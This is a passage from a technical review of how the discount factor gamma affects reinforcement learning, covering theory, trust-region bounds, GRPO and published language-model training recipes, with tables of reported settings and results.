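Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015), in *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy*, explain this as overfitting. In their setting, an agent estimates the transition rule of a Markov decision process from samples, then computes the best policy for that estimate as if it were exact. The task fixes the evaluation discount factor, γ_eval, used to measure the policy's true value. The agent may compute the policy with a lower discount factor, the guidance discount factor γ. When there is little data, the estimated transitions contain false routes to distant rewards, and an agent with a long horizon will choose some of them.

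Their first theorem makes γ a measure of complexity by relating it to the number of policies that, with the rewards fixed, would be optimal under at least one possible transition rule. At γ = 0 there is only one such policy, which takes the highest immediate reward in every state (assuming no ties). As γ rises, no policy leaves the set. For γ close enough to 1, the set contains at least |A|^(|S|−2) policies, where |S| is the number of states and |A| the number of actions, provided that some states offer a lower maximum reward than others. With 10 states and 2 actions, that is at least 256 of the 1,024 possible policies. The proof that the set only grows adds a chance of staying in the same state to every transition. This slows the process down, so that a larger γ ranks the policies in the slowed process exactly as the smaller γ ranked them in the original.

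The second theorem bounds the loss from using the guidance γ and the estimated transitions. With probability at least 1−δ,

loss ≤ R_max (γ_eval − γ) / ((1−γ_eval)(1−γ)) + (2R_max / (1−γ)²) √( ln(2|S||A||Π|/δ) / (2n) )

Here n is the number of samples for each state-action pair, and |Π| is the number of policies counted by the first theorem. The first term is the loss from using a γ below γ_eval, and it falls to zero as γ approaches γ_eval. The second term is the loss from overfitting, which grows with γ and shrinks with more data. An intermediate γ therefore tends to give the lowest bound, and the best γ rises as n grows.

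The bound is useful only for its shape. With 10 states, 2 actions, 20 samples per pair, rewards of at most 1 and γ = γ_eval = 0.99, the second term alone is over 11,000 at 95% confidence, but no policy can earn more than 100. If γ_eval is 1, the first term is infinite for every γ below 1, so the theorem does not cover an undiscounted goal.

The experiments show the predicted pattern much more convincingly. Jiang and colleagues generated 1,000 random problems with 10 states and 2 actions and set γ_eval to 0.99. For each problem they drew 1,000 data sets at each of four sizes, from 5 to 50 trajectories of 10 steps. The best guidance γ averaged between 0.4 and 0.65, far below 0.99, and rose with the amount of data. No fixed γ was best at every size, but choosing γ by cross-validation, which tests each candidate on held-out data, came close to the best fixed value at each size. A separate test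 used a search algorithm on a larger problem, RockSample, with a limit on search depth in place of γ. An intermediate depth gave the highest reward, and the best depth increased as the number of simulated trajectories rose from 5,000 to 100,000.

Amit, Meir and Ciosek (2020), in *Discount Factor as a Regularizer in Reinforcement Learning*, looked at the same effect in temporal-difference learning, where the agent learns a value function directly. They prove that lowering the discount factor from γ_eval to γ is equivalent to keeping γ_eval and adding a penalty on large value estimates. The proof is a rearrangement of the temporal-difference error:

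r + γV(s') − V(s) = (γ/γ_eval) [ (γ_eval/γ) r + γ_eval V(s') − V(s) − ((γ_eval−γ)/γ) V(s) ]

Adding a penalty c·V(s)² to the loss, with c = (γ_eval−γ)/(2γ), would produce the last term in the brackets. The reward is also slightly larger and the learning rate slightly smaller. Lowering γ from 1 to 0.99 corresponds to a penalty of only c ≈ 0.005, but the penalty applies at every step and its effects accumulate through bootstrapping. It reduces the value of a certain reward of 1 that is 1,000 steps away to 0.00004.

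Other parts of machine learning use this kind of penalty to discourage a model from fitting noise. In small grid worlds with γ_eval = 0.99, Amit and colleagues found that a lower γ substantially reduced the error in the estimated values when data were limited. A penalty on the size of the parameters did about as well. Both methods helped less when the data covered the states unevenly or when the process mixed quickly, meaning that its state soon depended little on where it started. On simulated robots, a γ of around 0.99 gave the best undiscounted reward with the maximum of 200,000 steps of experience, and lower values were generally better with fewer steps. The parameter penalty did better than discounting in some of these tests and worse in others.

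There is good reason to doubt that these gains carry over to text. A language model's transitions are deterministic and known, so it does not have to estimate them. The first theorem of Jiang and colleagues also assumes that immediate rewards distinguish between actions. With a terminal reward, every token before the last earns 0, so at γ = 0 these tokens are all tied and the simplest policy class contains no useful guidance. Amit and colleagues' results on uneven data also give reason for doubt, since training seldom visits the same long text twice. A critic for text can overfit, but a penalty can reduce overfitting without shortening the horizon.

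Lefebvre and Durand (2025) conclude in *On Shallow Planning Under Partial Observability* that a shorter planning horizon may help, especially when an agent sees only part of its environment. A web-browsing agent fits this description better than a model answering a maths question, because it cannot see most of the site it is working on.

### A discount in the goal and a discount in the estimator

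The distinction between γ_eval and the guidance γ also applies to policy-gradient training. *A Deeper Look at Discounting Mismatch in Actor-Critic Algorithms* (Zhang, Laroche et al., 2020) separates three uses of γ: defining the objective, weighting the policy updates, and setting what the critic learns to predict. In theory, all three should use the same value. Common implementations of PPO train the critic with γ below 1 but omit the discount when weighting policy updates, and people then judge the trained policy by its undiscounted reward.

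This mismatch introduces a bias, and Schulman and colleagues provide a way to see where it comes from. They define a response function, χ(l), as the change in the expected reward l steps later that results from taking a particular action now, compared with the policy's average. The advantage is the discounted sum of these changes:

A(s,a) = χ(0) + γ χ(1) + γ² χ(2) + …

A discount does little harm if the effects of an action die out within about 1/(1−γ) steps. The effects of opening B last much longer, with a response function that is nonzero only at delays of 9 and 999 steps. Choosing B removes the chance of a reward after 9 steps, which was worth 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3 on average. It also raises the expected reward after 999 steps from 0.3 to 0.75, a gain of 0.45. The undiscounted advantage is therefore −0.3 + 0.45 = +0.15. At γ = 0.99, the loss keeps 91% of its weight and the gain keeps 0.004%,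 so the discounted advantage is −0.274. If the goal is accuracy, this estimate has the wrong sign, and collecting more answers would make it more precise without correcting the sign.

If the goal really is discounted, the usual implementation is wrong in a different way. The objective for a T-token answer is then the average of γ^(T−1) R, and its exact gradient gives every token in the answer the same weight, γ^(T−1) R. This weight is the product of R and two discounts, γ^t for the token's position and γ^(T−1−t) for the delay until the reward. The usual implementation omits γ^t, so at γ = 0.99 the last hundred or so tokens of a long answer receive most of the update. That weighting doesn't follow from either the discounted or the undiscounted goal.

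*Analysis of On-policy Policy Gradient Methods under the Distribution Mismatch* (2025) proves that training without the missing factor still reaches the best discounted objective when the policy has separate parameters for each state. A neural network shares parameters among states, so an error remains possible, but the bound on that error vanishes as γ approaches 1. Zhang and colleagues built test environments in which the reward changes sign after a certain step, and restoring the factor improved performance there.

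Despite the bias, a discounted critic often works well on robots. Zhang and colleagues trained PPO on simulated robot tasks of at most 1,000 steps, with critic discounts of 0.95, 0.97, 0.99, 0.995 and 1, and scored the policies on undiscounted reward. The best value was always below 1, and γ = 1 usually lowered performance. Variance partly explains this, since an undiscounted return sums the noise in up to 1,000 rewards. To test whether variance was the only cause, they also trained the critic on one-step bootstrapped targets, which contain much less of this noise, and found that a γ below 1 was still better.

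They then gave the critic extra sampled transitions to average over, which should reduce noise further. With γ = 0.99, the results were roughly as expected, but with γ = 1, the extra transitions significantly reduced performance in four of six tasks. The researchers infer that a critic with a longer horizon generalises less well to states it has not trained on, so a lower γ may make the value function easier to learn as well as less noisy.

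These are the strongest results here for treating the discount purely as a setting of the estimator, but the variance argument is weaker for text. With a single reward of 0 or 1, the return at γ = 1 has a variance of at most 0.25, whether the answer has 10 tokens or 30,000. The gradient can still be very noisy because it sums contributions from every token, but a low γ reduces that noise by discarding the early tokens' share of the reward. The generalisation argument is harder to dismiss because critics for language models are often poor. Settling it would require a test on long answers.

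### Discount factors in game-playing systems

OpenAI lengthened the horizon while training OpenAI Five, a system that learned the video game Dota 2 with PPO. A game lasts about 45 minutes, and the system acts on every fourth frame, or about 20,000 times per game. OpenAI (2018) reported raising γ from 0.998 to 0.9997, which at 7.5 moves a second increased the half-life from 46 seconds to about five minutes. The longest half-life in the original PPO paper was half a second. OpenAI had expected such long horizons to require fundamentally new methods, but concluded that existing algorithms were enough at sufficient scale.

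*Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) reports that the effective horizon increased from 60 to 840 seconds over the whole project. The 840-second horizon matches the γ of 1 − 1/6300, or about 0.99984, in *Long-Term Planning and Situational Awareness in OpenAI Five* (2019). At the first move of a 20,000-move game, a reward at the end has a weight of about 4 × 10⁻¹⁸ with γ = 0.998 and 0.04 with γ = 0.99984.

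The team also tested the horizon directly by taking an agent trained with a horizon of 180 seconds and continuing its training with several different horizons. Longer horizons raised its win rate, with diminishing returns, up to the longest tested, at 6 to 12 minutes. The goal was to win, so a higher γ brought the estimator closer to the goal. But a second agent, trained from scratch with a horizon that rose only to 360 seconds, won over 98% of its games against the final OpenAI Five, so the last increase was evidently not essential. Both agents also earned rewards during the game for things like kills and wealth, so they had something to learn from well within the horizon.

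AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero, which learned board games by playing against themselves, were rewarded much more like a model answering a maths question. They received +1 or −1 at the end of the game and nothing before it. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (2019) reports that this reward was not discounted. The same paper introduced MuZero, a successor that allowed for discounted intermediate rewards because it also had to play Atari games, where points are scored along the way. The board games are a precedent for γ = 1 with a single terminal reward, although a game of Go usually takes fewer than 150 moves, far fewer than the tokens in a long reasoning answer.

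## Theory: what holds and what fails when gamma equals 1

Many standard theorems about policy-gradient training assume that γ is below 1. These include most convergence proofs and the guarantee that inspired PPO's limit on the size of updates.

### Finite values without a discount

A length limit keeps the return of an answer finite at γ = 1. If the only reward is a terminal reward between 0 and 1, V and Q also lie between 0 and 1 for every policy.

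The proofs need a discount for other reasons. One is the contraction property of the Bellman update. Another is the way theorists describe where a policy spends its time, the discounted state distribution:

d(s) = (1−γ) Σ_i γ^i P(s_i = s)

The factor (1−γ) makes these weights add up to 1. At γ = 1 the factor is 0, and the sum may be infinite if the agent keeps returning to s. The distribution is then undefined, and any convergence proof that relies on it no longer applies.

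Lee and Ryu (2025), in *Why Policy Gradient Algorithms Work for Undiscounted Total-Reward MDPs*, replace the discount with an assumption about the rewards. For every policy and starting state, the expected sum of the positive rewards and the expected sum of the negative rewards must both be finite. They note that RLHF and RLVR meet this condition because each episode has a single finite reward, given at the end. The assumption still allows episodes that never end, provided that the rewards eventually stop, and these episodes cause two problems that a discount would prevent.

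### Values that jump and greedy policies that wait

Lee and Ryu show both problems in one small example. In the first state, the agent can stay, for a reward of 0, or leave, for a reward of −1. Staying forever is optimal and has a value of 0. But an agent that leaves with probability ε > 0 at each step is certain to leave eventually, so its value is −1 however small ε is. The value jumps from −1 to 0 when ε reaches 0. Gradient methods rely on small changes in the policy having small effects on its value, so they fail at this jump. With γ < 1, the value is −ε/(1−γ(1−ε)), which approaches 0 smoothly as ε does. At γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.001, it is about −0.09.

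In some problems, an agent can stay in a state for a reward of 0 or leave and collect 1. When γ = 1, both actions have an optimal value of 1, because an agent that stays can still leave later. An agent that picks an action with the highest Q* may therefore stay at every step and never collect the reward. Q-learning could learn Q* perfectly and still produce this policy. For any γ below 1, staying is worth only γ, so leaving has the higher value.

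A length limit removes both problems from text generation. If the first example stops after T steps, its value is −(1−(1−ε)^T), which changes continuously with ε. The change can still be steep. With T = 30,000, raising ε from 0 to 0.0001 lowers the value from 0 to −0.95. In the second example, the model now has a last point at which it can still give its answer. Stalling past that point has a Q* of 0, so even a greedy policy collects the reward. It may wait until then to answer, because the undiscounted reward is the same whenever it answers.

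### A policy gradient theorem for γ = 1

For tasks without a length limit, Lee and Ryu use the fact that a softmax gives every action a positive probability. They divide states into recurrent ones, to which the agent is certain to return, and transient ones, to which it may never return. All such policies allow the same transitions and differ only in how often each occurs, so they have the same recurrent states. Recurrent states must have zero reward, or the total would be infinite, so V depends only on the transient states. Lee and Ryu prove that V changes continuously among these policies. The jump in the first example occurs only when the probability of leaving is exactly 0, which a softmax with finite logits never produces.

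This makes the gradient well defined, but it does not make the best policy reachable. Every softmax policy in the first example has a value of −1, and all the algorithms kept a positive error in Lee and Ryu's experiment on it. Lee and Ryu prove that the gap to the optimal value disappears if no reward is negative, as when a checker returns 1 or 0. That result does not cover a checker that returns −1 for wrong answers, but a length limit also closes the gap.

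In place of the discounted state distribution, they use the transient visitation measure, δ(s), which is the expected number of visits to each transient state. It is always finite, and it gives a policy gradient theorem with no γ in it:

∇V = Σ_s δ(s) Σ_a ∇π(a|s) Q(s,a)

The formula is simpler for text because an answer only grows. It reaches any given unfinished text at most once, and δ(s) is the probability that it does. Answers sampled from the model reach each text with exactly this probability, so the ordinary REINFORCE update, which averages Q(s,a) ∇log π(a|s) over sampled answers and counts each token equally, gives the correct gradient.

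Lee and Ryu also prove convergence in the tabular case, where the policy has separate parameters for each state. Their strongest results are for the natural policy gradient, which rescales the gradient to allow for how strongly each parameter affects the policy. With non-negative rewards and a constant step size η, the gap to the optimal value after k updates is at most

( D/η + C·V_max ) / (k+1)

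Here D measures how far the initial policy is from an optimal one, V_max is the highest optimal value of any state, and C is the expected number of steps the optimal policy takes to finish from the worst starting state. C plays the role of 1/(1−γ) in discounted proofs. If optimal answers take 30,000 tokens and the reward is at most 1, the C term alone requires about 3 million updates before the bound guarantees a gap of 0.01. Step sizes that grow at a suitable rate make the gap shrink geometrically. In two grid worlds with 16 and 21 squares, the growing step sizes were fastest, as the theory predicts.

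Language models are far from the tabular case. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10^500 texts of 100 tokens, and the network shares its parameters among all of them. The convergence theorems also require that training can start from any state, whereas language models start from a set of prompts. Lee and Ryu leave both neural networks and the unrescaled softmax gradient to future work. Their theorems establish that the undiscounted objective is sound and that the usual gradient formula is correct for it, but they don't establish whether PPO or GRPO will find a good policy for a large network.

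### The missing factor in actor-critic code

When the objective is discounted, γ enters the policy gradient in two places:

∇J_γ = E[ Σ_t γ^t ∇log π(a_t|s_t) Q_γ(s_t,a_t) ]

Q_γ contains one discount. Common implementations of PPO and other actor-critic algorithms, which train a policy alongside a critic, omit the other, γ^t.

Nota and Thomas (2019), in *Is the Policy Gradient a Gradient?*, asked whether the resulting update is the gradient of some other objective. They prove that in general it is not the gradient of any function. Their counterexample amounts to a two-token answer that earns 1 if both tokens are right. Let p₁ be the probability that the first token is right and p₂ the probability that the second is right after a correct first token. Each depends on its own parameter, θ₁ or θ₂. The usual update changes the two parameters in proportion to

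F₁ = γ p₁′ p₂ and F₂ = p₁ p₂′

where the prime marks a derivative. If F were the gradient of a smooth function, differentiating F₁ by θ₂ would give the same result as differentiating F₂ by θ₁. The results are γp₁′p₂′ and p₁′p₂′, which differ for every γ below 1. At γ = 1 they agree, and F is the gradient of p₁p₂, the probability of a correct answer.

An update can work without being a gradient. In this example F₁ and F₂ are both positive, so training still makes both tokens more likely to be right. Nota and Thomas built a second example in which the update fails. A single parameter sets the probability p of choosing action 1 in two successive states, and γ is 0. In the first state, action 1 earns 1 and action 2 loses 1. In the second, action 1 earns 4 less than action 2 immediately, but the total reward from that state on is 98 after action 1 and −98 after action 2. The first state contributes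 2p(1−p) to the parameter's update and the second contributes −4p(1−p), so training converges on action 2, the worst choice under both the discounted and the undiscounted objective. Including γ^t would have removed the second state's contribution. The example is extreme, but neural networks also share parameters between early and late states.

Nota and Thomas also reviewed eight algorithms in a popular code library, including PPO. All eight implementations left out the factor, and only one of the eight original papers acknowledged the choice.

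*On the Convergence of Discounted Policy Gradient Methods* (2022) treats the usual update, which leaves out γ^t, as a biased approximation to the undiscounted gradient, on the grounds that the discounted objective rarely reflects what practitioners want. On this reading, leaving out γ^t is correct and the bias comes from the critic.

Zhang and colleagues take the same view for undiscounted goals, and tried to explain why a discounted critic still did better on their simulated robots. To separate the effect of horizon length from that of noise, they trained critics to predict the undiscounted reward over the next H steps, with H from 16 to 1,024. When the network learned only the horizons up to H, the best H was usually below 1,024. When it learned all 1,024 horizons and the policy update used only one, H = 1,024 was almost always among the best. They infer that different horizons need different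 internal features, and that the features for long horizons may be harder to learn. In a separate calculation without sampling noise, on a chain of 100 states with 30 random features each, the average error of the best possible fit rose with γ.

This advantage of short horizons may not carry over to text. With one terminal reward, a critic with a 100-token horizon should predict 0 until near the end of the answer. These predictions are easy to learn, but they give no information about whether the early reasoning is sound.

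If the goal is to maximize discounted return, the theoretically correct update includes the factor γ^t. Yet ordinary PPO, which omits this factor, beat PPO with it in 8 of 12 combinations of robot and γ, even when Zhang and colleagues scored the policies on discounted return. The two updates differ by a term weighted by 1−γ^t. In their explanation, this term trains the network on late steps that the correct update almost ignores, which may improve the features that early and late steps share. They tested this by applying the extra term to a second output that shared the network's layers but did not control the robot. This version improved on the theoretically correct one in all 8 cases and roughly matched ordinary PPO in 5. In the environments where the reward changes sign, what the network learns from late steps is wrong for early ones, and ordinary PPO lost by a large margin in 10 of the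 12 combinations.

The dispute over the γ^t factor doesn't matter when γ = 1, because γ^t is then 1 at every step. The difference term has a weight of 0, and the update is the same with or without the factor. Any remaining bias in PPO's gradient comes from λ and the critic.

### The trust-region bound

PPO's clipping grew out of an earlier algorithm, trust region policy optimisation (TRPO), which came with a guarantee. The algorithm estimates the return of a new policy from states that the old policy visited. This estimate, the surrogate, becomes less reliable as the policies move apart, because they then visit different states. The classical bound limits the error:

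J(new) ≥ surrogate − ( 4γ A_max / (1−γ)² ) · D²

A_max is the largest absolute advantage, and D is the largest total variation distance between the two policies across all states. The total variation distance in a state is half the sum of the absolute changes in the action probabilities, so moving 10 percentage points of probability from one token to another gives a distance of 0.1. If the surrogate's gain is larger than the penalty, the new policy is certain to be better.

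The penalty grows without limit as γ approaches 1. In *Fibration Policy Optimization*, Li, Tsu and colleagues (2026) derive a maximum distance of (1−γ)/(8γ) for an update based on this bound.

| γ | Penalty coefficient (A_max = 1) | Largest distance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 360 | 0.014 |
| 0.99 | 39,600 | 0.0013 |
| 0.999 | 4 million | 0.00013 |
| 0.9999 | 400 million | 0.000013 |
| 1 | infinite | 0 |

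Li and colleagues' "vanishing theorem" covers the last row. At γ = 1 the only policy inside the trust region is the old one, so an algorithm that stays inside it can't learn anything. They conclude that the classical formula can't supply the limit at γ = 1, though stable training there may still be possible. The formula is hardly practical just below 1 either. At γ = 0.99, raising a token's probability from 50% to 60%, which PPO's usual clipping band permits, moves the policy about 80 times as far as the formula allows. PPO's band does not depend on γ, so PPO still runs at γ = 1, but without the guarantee.

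Li and colleagues propose keeping the trust region and treating its size as a hyperparameter. Their algorithm, FiberPO, limits the average drift of a whole answer, measured separately for tokens that became more likely and tokens that became less likely. It also limits how far each token departs from that average. If all the tokens in an answer move together, PPO may clip most of them at once. FiberPO can still use the differences between them, and it pushes the answer back if its overall drift exceeds the limit.

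Li and colleagues argue that language model developers can't practically stay within the classical theory by starting with γ below 1 and raising it gradually during training. The reward is usually all or nothing and comes at the end, so a low γ suppresses the signal that training depends on. Each change in γ also changes the scale of the rewards, which could destabilise training further. This argument is based on the shape of the reward, not on experiments. OpenAI did raise γ successfully while training its Dota 2 system, but that system also earned rewards during the game. The more basic objection is that the permitted update shrinks to nothing as γ rises, as the table shows, so the guarantee would be lost at the end of the schedule anyway.

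The better remedy is to derive a bound for episodes of limited length. Zhang and colleagues proved one for γ = 1 in which the square of the maximum episode length replaces 1/(1−γ)². Qi, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, give a version for text:

J(new) − J(old) ≥ L − 2ξ T(T−1) D²

L is the gain that the surrogate predicts, ξ is the largest absolute reward and T is the maximum length. The bound is finite at γ = 1 but still very strict for long answers. L cannot exceed 2ξTD, so the right-hand side can be positive only if the distance D is below 1/(T−1), or about 0.00003 for 30,000 tokens. The discount was therefore not the only obstacle. Small changes at many tokens can add up to a very different answer, and any worst-case guarantee has to allow for this.

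Qi and colleagues prove a second bound with a penalty of 4ξ times the expected sum of the distances at all the tokens in an answer. They describe it as tighter for long answers. However, L is never more than 2ξ times the same sum, so this bound can't guarantee an improvement and only limits how much worse the new policy could be.

Other researchers have tried to weaken the dependence on length. In *Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2025) derive bounds on the surrogate's error that grow as T^1.5 or T instead of T². Clipping tokens one by one does not control the distances in these bounds, so their method discards every answer that violates the trust region. *Beyond Uniform Token-Level Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a bound that weights the change at each token by the number of tokens still to come. Even when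 the reward has no discount, a token's position matters because an early change can affect everything after it. The accompanying algorithm therefore sets stricter limits at the start of an answer and relaxes them later.

### Does a response-level reward make γ irrelevant?

He and colleagues claim that their theorem on whole-answer scores holds whatever the value of γ. The score for an answer is the discounted sum of the hidden token rewards r_t:

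RM = Σ_t γ^(t−1) r_t

The exact gradient of the discounted objective is then

∇J = E[ Σ_t E[ RM | first t tokens ] ∇log π(w_t) ]

where w_t is the t-th token. No γ appears in this formula, and the proof is sound: adding the rewards from before token t completes the sum that defines RM without biasing the gradient.

But γ is still present in the definition of RM, and the algorithm needs no setting for it only because whoever defined the score has already chosen one. In the earlier example with two openings, training on a checker's raw scores of 1 and 0 makes the long, more accurate opening B more likely. If the objective has γ = 0.99 and the hidden reward is on the last token, the theorem requires a score of 0.99^(T−1) for a correct answer of T tokens, and the short opening A becomes more likely instead. The same formula gives the exact gradient in both cases, but the updates go in opposite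 directions.

For a checker that returns 1 or 0 regardless of length, the appropriate choice is γ = 1. He et al. acknowledge in their proof that putting the full score on the last token "suggests γ=1" and that the score would otherwise need a factor of γ^(T−1). The choice is less clear for a human rating of a whole answer, because nobody knows how the rater weighed the early parts against the late ones.

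He and colleagues also work out what happens if the action values include a discount but the policy update leaves out γ^(t−1). The update then multiplies token t's weight in the exact gradient by 1/γ^(t−1). With γ = 0.99, the 1,000th token gets about 23,000 times the weight it has in the exact gradient. This is the same mismatch as in actor-critic code, and its effect is the opposite of what a developer would want if they lowered γ to emphasise the early tokens.

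## Published training recipes: what gamma is set to and the reasons given

In early work at OpenAI on training language models from human preferences, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) set γ to 1. Their paper, *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, describes training a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2 to continue passages in a given style and to summarise articles. They used the PPO2 implementation of PPO and kept the default values for parameters they did not list. Since they list γ separately, they probably chose its value deliberately, but they give no reason for it.

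Choosing γ = 1 mattered little at the time because the style continuations were only 24 tokens long. Even with γ = 0.99, the return at the first token would have been 79% of the final reward. By the time models were writing answers of thousands of tokens, γ = 1 was already the convention.

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) ran PPO on a reward model's score for each summary. In 2022, InstructGPT applied PPO to following instructions more generally. Ramamurthy, Ammanabrolu and colleagues (2022), in *Is Reinforcement Learning (Not) for Natural Language Processing*, describe InstructGPT and similar work as equivalent to training with γ = 1, and report that most reinforcement learning on text used that value. They disagree with this choice and set γ below 1 in their own library, RL4LMs.

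### Documented settings

Later papers differ on whether to discount. *Learning to Generate Better Than Your LLM* (2023) trained GPT-J to write summaries of up to 50 tokens with γ = 1. *Mitigating Approximate Memorization in Language Models via Dissimilarity Learned Policy* (2023) used γ = 0.95 on GPT-Neo models, and *Post-Training Large Language Models via Reinforcement Learning from Self-Feedback* (2025) used γ = 0.98. *Entropy-Regularized Token-Level Policy Optimization for Language Agent Reinforcement* (2024) trained a code-writing agent with discounting between turns but not between the tokens within a turn.

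In the table, a dash means that the algorithm has no λ or that the entry covers γ only.

| Date | System or library | Action unit | γ | λ | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | GPT-2, style and summaries, PPO | Token | 1 | PPO2 default | Ziegler and colleagues |
| 2022 | RL4LMs, GPT-2 on film reviews, PPO | Token | 0.95 in the text, 0.99 in the list of settings | 0.95 | Ramamurthy and colleagues |
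| 2023 | GPT-J, summaries, PPO | Token | 1 | 0.95 | *Learning to Generate Better Than Your LLM* |
| 2023 | GPT-Neo, reducing memorisation, PPO | Token | 0.95 | – | *Mitigating Approximate Memorization in Language Models via Dissimilarity Learned Policy* |
| 2024 | Code-writing agent, soft Q-values | Token, grouped into turns | 0.99 between turns, 1 within a turn | – | *Entropy-Regularized Token-Level Policy Optimization for Language Agent Reinforcement* |
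| 2024–2025 | DeepSeekMath and DeepSeek-R1, GRPO | Whole answer | None, equivalent to 1 | – | *DeepSeekMath*, *DeepSeek-R1* |
| 2025 | Training from self-feedback, PPO | Token | 0.98 | 0.95 | *Post-Training Large Language Models via Reinforcement Learning from Self-Feedback* |
| Current | Textbook example code, advantages with a critic | Token | 1 | 0.95 | Lambert |
| 2026 | Nearly all training frameworks for language models | Mostly token | 1 | – | Yang and colleagues |

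The table over-represents exceptions, because a paper that departs from the convention is more likely to discuss γ. The last two rows are better evidence of what is usual. Lambert reports that virtually all RLHF implementations use γ = 1.0, and Yang and colleagues write in their June 2026 survey that researchers rarely explore other values. Both are general statements by people who know the field, not counts of libraries or training runs.

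The popularity of γ = 1 is not evidence that it works best, since a developer who simply keeps a library's default provides no information about the alternatives. The leading closed laboratories mostly do not publish γ, so the public record omits many of the largest training runs. If one of these laboratories had found that 0.99999 worked better, outsiders would probably not know.

The PPO rows with γ = 1 also involve some discounting in effect, because λ = 0.95 gives later TD errors less weight in the advantage estimate. In a 50-token answer, the error at the last token has a weight of only 8% in the first token's advantage. Researchers have tested λ separately, mostly on much longer answers.

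### Why GRPO has no discount to set

GRPO does not require a choice of γ because its advantage formula treats the whole answer as one action. The reward R immediately follows that action, so the return equals R for every value of γ.

The algorithm still has to update a model that produces tokens. The probability of an answer y is the product of its token probabilities, so its logarithm is a sum:

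log π(y|x) = Σ_t log π(w_t|s_t)

Here x is the prompt, w_t is the t-th token and s_t is the text before it. If b is the baseline, the gradient for the single action is

(R − b) ∇log π(y|x) = Σ_t (R − b) ∇log π(w_t|s_t)

Every token in an answer gets the same weight, R − b, where R is the reward and b is the baseline. GRPO also divides this by the group's standard deviation, which is the same for every token. A token-level method with a discount would use the return γ^(T−t)R at token t of a T-token answer. If R is nonzero, this return is the same at every token only when γ = 1.

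Like GRPO, RLOO gives one advantage to the whole answer, using the average score of the other answers to the same prompt as its baseline. GSPO and CISPO do too, because they change how GRPO limits its updates but keep its advantage. Because these algorithms are popular, much training is undiscounted without anyone having had to think about γ.

Omitting the discount is a real choice in the version of GRPO where a reward model scores each reasoning step, because there are future rewards to discount. Lambert describes the advantage of a token in this version as the sum of the normalised scores of the steps that follow, with no discount.

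A developer could add a discount to ordinary GRPO by multiplying the score of each T-token answer by γ^(T−1) before comparing the group. But dividing by the standard deviation would give even a tiny discount a large effect. Suppose all 16 answers to a question are correct, eight with 1,000 tokens and eight with 1,100. Without the discount, every advantage is 0. With γ = 0.99999, the scores are about 0.9901 and 0.9891, and the normalised advantages are +1 and −1. A score difference of about 0.001 would therefore push the model towards shorter answers at full strength. Without the division, as in the variant Dr. GRPO, the advantages would be about ±0.0005.

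Ordinary GRPO also treats tokens differently depending on answer length, because its standard form averages the loss over the tokens of each answer. A token in a 10-token answer gets 100 times the weight of a token in a 1,000-token answer with the same advantage. In the example of the two openings, this changes the average weight on the opening token from −0.10 to −0.01 for the short opening A, and from +0.15 to +0.00015 for the long opening B. The signs stay the same, so training still favours B, whereas a discount of 0.99 reversed the preference. However, the averaging penalises each token of a long wrong answer very little, so training does less to discourage rambling in wrong answers. DAPO, another GRPO variant, averages over all the tokens in a batch, and Dr. GRPO divides by a fixed maximum length. Both give tokens in short and long answers equal weight.

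### The reasons given for γ = 1

Lambert argues that because the reward model scores the complete answer, training should improve the complete answer, and giving earlier tokens less weight has "no principled justification". This is consistent with the undiscounted objective, whose exact gradient gives each token in an answer the same weight.

The premise that the only reward is a single final score is only partly true of RLHF with PPO, because the drift penalty applies at every token. It is more accurate for RLVR, where many developers have now switched the drift penalty off. Some recipes also include rewards for particular stretches of text. *Demystifying Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) gives each type of reward its own γ, with a low value for a repetition penalty, so that it falls on the repeated words, and a higher value for correctness, where too low a value hurt performance.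 The argument from a single final score therefore supports γ = 1 for that score, but not necessarily for other rewards.

Yang and colleagues cite the length limit, but that limit only makes γ = 1 permissible and doesn't show that it works best. The simulated robot tasks described earlier also had a step limit, and PPO still did best on them with a critic discount below 1.

A better argument is that the user cares whether an answer is right, not how many tokens it took, so a correct proof is just as good at 20,000 tokens. This argument is about the goal, and it seems right to measure success without a discount when a checker returns 1 or 0. That doesn't mean the critic must also use γ = 1, since a lower value can in principle give a better estimator for an undiscounted goal.

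Users and developers care somewhat about length, and developers usually put this preference into the reward while keeping γ at 1. Yang and colleagues describe several ways of doing so. ThinkPrune gives no reward to an answer over a token limit and tightens the limit in successive rounds of training. DAPO subtracts a penalty that grows with the overrun. These methods let a developer choose which lengths are acceptable, whereas a discount reduces the reward by the same fraction for every extra token, including the tokens in which a model checks its work. The survey nevertheless suggests studying whether a discount helps when combined with such penalties.

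The remaining argument is that a lower gamma penalises long answers and leaves early tokens with almost no credit. Researchers seem to disagree about which tokens lose credit. Li and colleagues write that a discount suppresses later tokens, whereas Lambert worries about earlier ones, but they measure the discount from different points. If it is measured from the prompt, a reward at the end of a long answer is worth little. The usual PPO code measures it from each token, so the last tokens still get nearly the full reward and the first ones get almost none.

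The severity of this problem depends almost entirely on length. At γ = 0.99, the first token of a 48-token text has a return of 62% of the final reward, while the first token of a 30,000-token answer has a return of effectively zero. The argument is therefore decisive against a per-token γ of 0.99, a usual setting in classical reinforcement learning, for long reasoning. It has little force against 0.99 in short texts or against values such as 0.999999 at any length, so it doesn't show that γ has to be exactly 1.

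### RL4LMs

Ramamurthy and colleagues used a discount of γ = 0.95 per token to reduce the credit given to early tokens. They argued that γ = 1 turns text generation into a contextual bandit and that this made training unstable. In their experience, discounting also kept the language more natural.

They tested this by having the 117-million-parameter GPT-2 continue partial film reviews as positively as possible. The reward combines a classifier's sentiment score with the usual per-token drift penalty. They compared three values of γ under both PPO and their own algorithm, NLPO, a form of PPO that samples only from the more probable tokens. The table gives averages over five runs. Perplexity measures how improbable the text is under a language model, so lower values suggest more natural language.

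| γ | PPO sentiment | PPO perplexity | NLPO sentiment | NLPO perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.489 | 32.4 | 0.489 | 32.4 |
| 0.5 | 0.511 | 35.9 | 0.490 | 37.3 |
| 0.95 | 0.605 | 33.5 | 0.637 | 32.7 |
| 1 | 0.651 | 41.0 | 0.624 | 43.7 |

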